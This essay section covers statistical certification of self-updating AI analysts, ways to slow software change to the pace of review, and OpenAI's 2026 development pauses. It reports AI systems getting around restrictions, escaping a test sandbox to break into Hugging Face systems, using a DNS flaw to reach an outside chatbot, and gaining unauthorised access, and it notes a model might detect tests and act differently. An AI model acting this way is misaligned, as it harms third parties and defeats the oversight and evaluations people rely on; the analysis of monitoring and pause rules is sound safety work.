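Retesting every version lets lucky passes accumulate, just as false alarms do in daily monitoring. If each version that makes too many errors has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 such versions and more than 99% after 100. An AI agent that improves itself could propose that many in a day.

Sun and colleagues solve this by setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it among all the versions that will ever exist. Suppose the certifier will accept a 5% chance of ever approving an invalid version. Version number k then gets this share:

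0.05 × 6 / (π²k²)

The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many versions there are, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to π²/6. The table shows how strict the test becomes. The last column gives the number of new test cases a version must complete without error, assuming that a version is invalid if it gets more than 5% of cases wrong.

| Version | Allowed chance of passing if invalid | Test cases without an error |
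| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 33 | 69 |
| 2 | 1 in 132 | 96 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,290 | 158 |
| 20 | 1 in 13,160 | 185 |
| 100 | 1 in 329,000 | 248 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 30 billion | 471 |

The allowed chance for version 20 is 400 times smaller than for version 1, but the test is less than three times as long. An invalid version could fail on any extra case, so its chance of a perfect record falls very quickly as cases are added.

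Requiring a perfect record would reject many good versions, though. A version with a 1% error rate would complete 185 cases without an error only 16% of the time. In practice, a certifier would use a longer test and allow a few errors. The required length depends heavily on how far the version's true error rate is below the limit. By the formula that Sun and colleagues derive, halving that gap can quadruple the number of cases needed.

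Sun and colleagues developed the method for AI analysts, agents that analyse data and make a yes-or-no decision. One decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. For each decision, they limit the chance of answering yes when the truth is no to 5%. They also allow a 0.5% chance of ever approving an invalid version. To meet both limits, they hold every version to an error rate of 4.52%.

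The validator freezes each proposed version and then simulates new studies in which the correct answer is no. It approves the version only if the upper confidence limit on the version's error rate is low enough in every type of study. The studies must be new each time because a version could otherwise memorise the answers to the stored cases and answer yes to everything else. It would then pass every test but be wrong in every other study where the correct answer was no.

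In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed an update in each of ten rounds, with 20 separate runs for each way of approving updates. When updates to the drug analyst went live unchecked, every run included a version with an error rate above 5%, and the worst reached 9.8%. Checking updates against a fixed set of test cases let such versions through in 20% of runs. With the new method, no version exceeded 4.5%. The final versions had 82% of the power (the ability to recognise products that are equivalent) that a perfect judge of updates would have achieved.

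The second analyst decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. The fixed test cases worked slightly better here than the new method, with 98% of the perfect judge's power rather than 96%, and no invalid versions. All the seriously faulty updates happened to fail on cases in the fixed set. In one run under the new method, Claude proposed checking the sales data every day and launching as soon as the numbers looked good, which raised the error rate to 17%. The validator rejected this, so Claude designed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

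Some updates need no new test. Suppose a language model chooses which of four approved calculations an analyst uses. The validator can test the worst case, in which the analyst answers yes whenever any of the four calculations gives a yes. If the error rate is within the limit in that case, it will stay within the limit whichever model makes the choice, so the developer can replace the model freely.

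Sun and colleagues suggest using their method within the FDA's change plans, where it would prevent a manufacturer from testing version after version on the same 300 patients. But Fibresolve would then need new patients with confirmed diagnoses for each version, and finding them takes far longer than generating simulated studies. For a general chatbot, nobody can simulate an unlimited supply of conversations with known right answers.

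The guarantee also depends on the quality of the simulations. Approved versions of the drug analyst stayed within the 5% limit on at least 666 of 690 types of study that its validator hadn't used, and the worst error rate was 5.8%. The proof assumes that a version can't tell simulated studies from real ones. That was safe to assume in these experiments, because fixed code made the calculations, but a capable language model might recognise the test and behave differently in real use.

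## When should change be slowed to the pace of inspection?

A team that can't inspect changes as fast as they arrive can reduce the number of changes. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) gives figures from a company that sells merge queues. Its engineers averaged 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and about 2.7 in 2026, but a reviewer could handle no more than before. With seven Claude sessions running at once, Danjou was producing more code and reviewing it less well.

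### Limits on open work, daily caps and freezes

The simplest way to slow change to the pace of inspection is to limit how many changes can be open at once. For example, an engineer or agent with three open pull requests might have to wait until one has merged or closed before submitting another. In any steady queue, the average time a change stays open equals the number of open changes divided by the number the team finishes each day. If a team has 400 changes open and finishes 100 a day, each stays open for four days on average. If the team limits open changes to 100, the average falls to one day, and the team still finishes 100 a day.

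Part of that gain only moves the wait to before the work starts. But starting later still helps, because a written change can go out of date while it waits for review. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay about overloaded software projects, points out that many pull requests eventually become too old to merge. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when the essay appeared.

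Teams may also lose little by starting less work. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, which provides CI to other companies. In those runs, activity was high on the branches where developers prepare changes, but throughput on main was flat or falling.

If a team limits only the number of changes, people have an incentive to make each one bigger, so the team needs to limit size as well. Woodruff recommends capping the size of changes and generating half as much code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) proposes using written specifications to constrain what agents generate, so that they produce less code and it contains fewer defects.

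Daily caps on changes from automated sources, like RADAR's, are most useful for containing damage. If an agent starts making a subtle mistake and the team takes three days to notice, a cap of 50 changes a day leaves at most 150 to check.

A release freeze stops all releases for a period, such as the weeks before Christmas at an online shop. Users are safer during the freeze, but the next release can be riskier. A team that keeps merging 50 changes a day through a freeze of ten working days will have 500 to release at the end. If something then breaks, finding the change responsible can take nine rounds of tests, with each round halving the number of possible changes.

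### Error budgets

Caps and freezes apply whether or not the changes are doing any harm, whereas an error budget slows a team only when its service has been failing too often. The team sets a reliability target, and the budget is the amount of failure that the target permits. For example, a target of 99.9% availability permits 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. The team can keep releasing until the budget runs out, then holds back new features while engineers work on repairs and better tests.

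Here is how a hypothetical team might spend its budget, counting failures over the last 30 days:

| Day | Event | Minutes of failure | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A bad release takes the service down for 12 minutes | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | A database fault takes it down for 20 minutes | 32 | 11.2 |
| 17 | Another bad release takes it down for 15 minutes | 47 | −3.8, so new features wait |
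| 34 | The failure on day 4 is now more than 30 days old | 35 | 8.2, so features resume |

Under this rule, a team can make changes faster if they do less harm. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes a ten-minute outage and nothing else fails. A budget of 43.2 minutes then allows about 4,300 changes in 30 days, or 144 a day. To go ten times as fast, the team must reduce faulty changes to one in 10,000 or cut each outage to one minute. Staged release also makes the budget last longer. If the team counts failures in proportion to the users affected, a fault that reaches 1% of users for an hour uses only 36 seconds of the budget.

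The length of the review queue is a poor guide to when a team should slow down. A team with 1,000 changes waiting may be doing no harm, because none of them has reached users. Another team may have no queue because its reviewers approve every change without reading it. A rule based on queue length would slow the first team but not the second. It would also encourage reviewers to approve changes faster, which would not shorten outages.

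But an error budget counts only the harm a team measures, and only after it has happened. Neither the tax report that leaves out archived invoices nor a leak of customers' records would use up any of the budget. Error budgets therefore suit faults that are visible and tolerable in small amounts. If a team can't accept a kind of harm even once, it has to slow down before it has measured any.

### Restrictions in open-source projects

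Open-source maintainers have often limited who may submit changes. Pi and Ghostty, for example, automatically close pull requests from people their maintainers don't yet trust. According to *The Final Bottleneck*, Pi's maintainers also take "OSS vacations", or breaks from open-source work, to slow contributions that arrive too fast to review.

Closing pull requests automatically shortens the queue, but Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether it improves the code. The rule applies to strangers in general, so a newcomer who wrote a good fix by hand is treated the same as someone who submitted an agent's output without reading it. Companies can't copy the approach directly, because most of their changes come from their own employees and agents.

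### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, involving a model that could work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions in ways the existing tests hadn't covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of its actions. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

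That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident, along with preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for models the company doesn't plan to release.

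In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs stayed stopped until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety research.

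OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping a run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule covered this job and nobody had wrongly dismissed the alert, the job should have stopped about two hours sooner.

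OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. By November it could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though that speed makes little difference if people take hours to give the order.

The pauses led to specific repairs, but the August pause did not prevent the September breach. The pauses were also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20% and predicts that customers will wait longer for new releases.

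OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, it runs in isolation. Staff may then give it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Public release requires further tests, which for the most capable models include tests by outsiders. The reviews take place when a model is about to reach more people or systems, so OpenAI doesn't have to review every change to its weights.

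In late September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows that the company will hold back a model it has already paid to train, but outsiders can't tell what harm this prevented.

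OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

### What slowing down costs

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years of software production using a model in which AI affects both how much code people produce and its quality. According to Woodruff, projected output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4%, and there would be 2.8 times as much software in 2031 as in the slower case.

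A simpler calculation gives a similar limit. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the time spent on software. If that part took no time and everything else took as long as before, the same people could finish only 33% to 54% more work in the same time.

The difference between the two simulated figures is better read as the value of faster review, provided that faster review catches as many faults as review does now. It does not measure the output lost by capping new code, because in the slower case review holds back output even though nobody limits coding. A cap set at the pace of review would therefore lose little finished work. Woodruff worries that the prospect of 341.4% will push companies to make review merely look faster, by letting models approve more changes or by setting targets for merge times. Approval times would then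 fall just as they would if review had improved.

Delay is more harmful when the change is a repair. If a security fix waits ten days for inspection, attackers have ten more days to use the flaw. But a protective update can also cause failures if it goes out too fast. In 2024, a CrowdStrike file meant to help protect devices against new attacks crashed more than eight million of them. The company had not staged its release.

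A team deciding whether to delay a security patch for more testing can compare the risk of an attack while it waits with the risk that the patch causes an outage. Suppose the unpatched flaw has a 1% chance per day of leading to an attack that would cost $1 million, so each day of waiting costs $10,000 on average. If another day of testing would lower the chance of a $500,000 outage by half a percentage point, it would save only $2,500 on average, and the team should release the patch now. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% a day, waiting would cost $1,000 on average and the extra testing would be worthwhile.

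Caps and freezes on changes should include a faster route for urgent repairs, with its own tests. Someone also has to check that the changes sent through it are repairs, because a team that wants to release a new feature during a freeze has a reason to call it a repair.

### Should anything merge faster than it can be checked?

If changes merge faster than a team can check them, unchecked code accumulates and later changes build on it. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that people need to understand what machines write for as long as people are accountable for it. Limiting merges to the rate at which the team can check them would stop the accumulation. It would also give managers a reason to pay for better tests and tools, since they could speed up only by improving inspection. But the rule needs a fixed definition of "checked". Otherwise, a team under pressure can comply by reading less carefully,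 as reviewers seem to have done at the company He and colleagues studied.

But if a careful AI company pauses while a careless competitor carries on, the pause may only help the competitor get ahead. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI has already cut inspection time, giving some testers days for work that would normally take months, after allowing six months for GPT-4.

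This is a strong objection to relying on one company's restraint, but it also supports common limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a related problem at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access during testing after accidentally receiving an internet connection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, according to Beaumont. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a possible basis for common limits, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if the promised safeguards aren't in place. Each company would still need a way to verify that the others had paused.

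A team can also save time by slowing only the changes that are hard to undo. Danjou would reserve close review for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared interfaces or are hard to roll back. Suppose 5% of the 30,000 changes on Anthropic's busiest day fell into these groups. Reviewing those 1,500 changes for ten minutes each would take 31 people a full day, compared with 625 people for all 30,000. Spending an hour on each of the 1,500 would take 188 people.

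It is hard to decide which changes belong in that 5%. Danjou would automatically merge a library upgrade that passes its tests and security scan and has a clean list of changes, but such an upgrade could still leak data, and reverting it would not undo the leak. A team should therefore sort changes by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, rather than by how easily the team can restore the old code.

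For AI models, a limit on the pace of change that begins at public release would come too late to prevent harm during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any release, and retraining the models could not undo the break-in. Release is still a clear point at which to slow down, because a developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.
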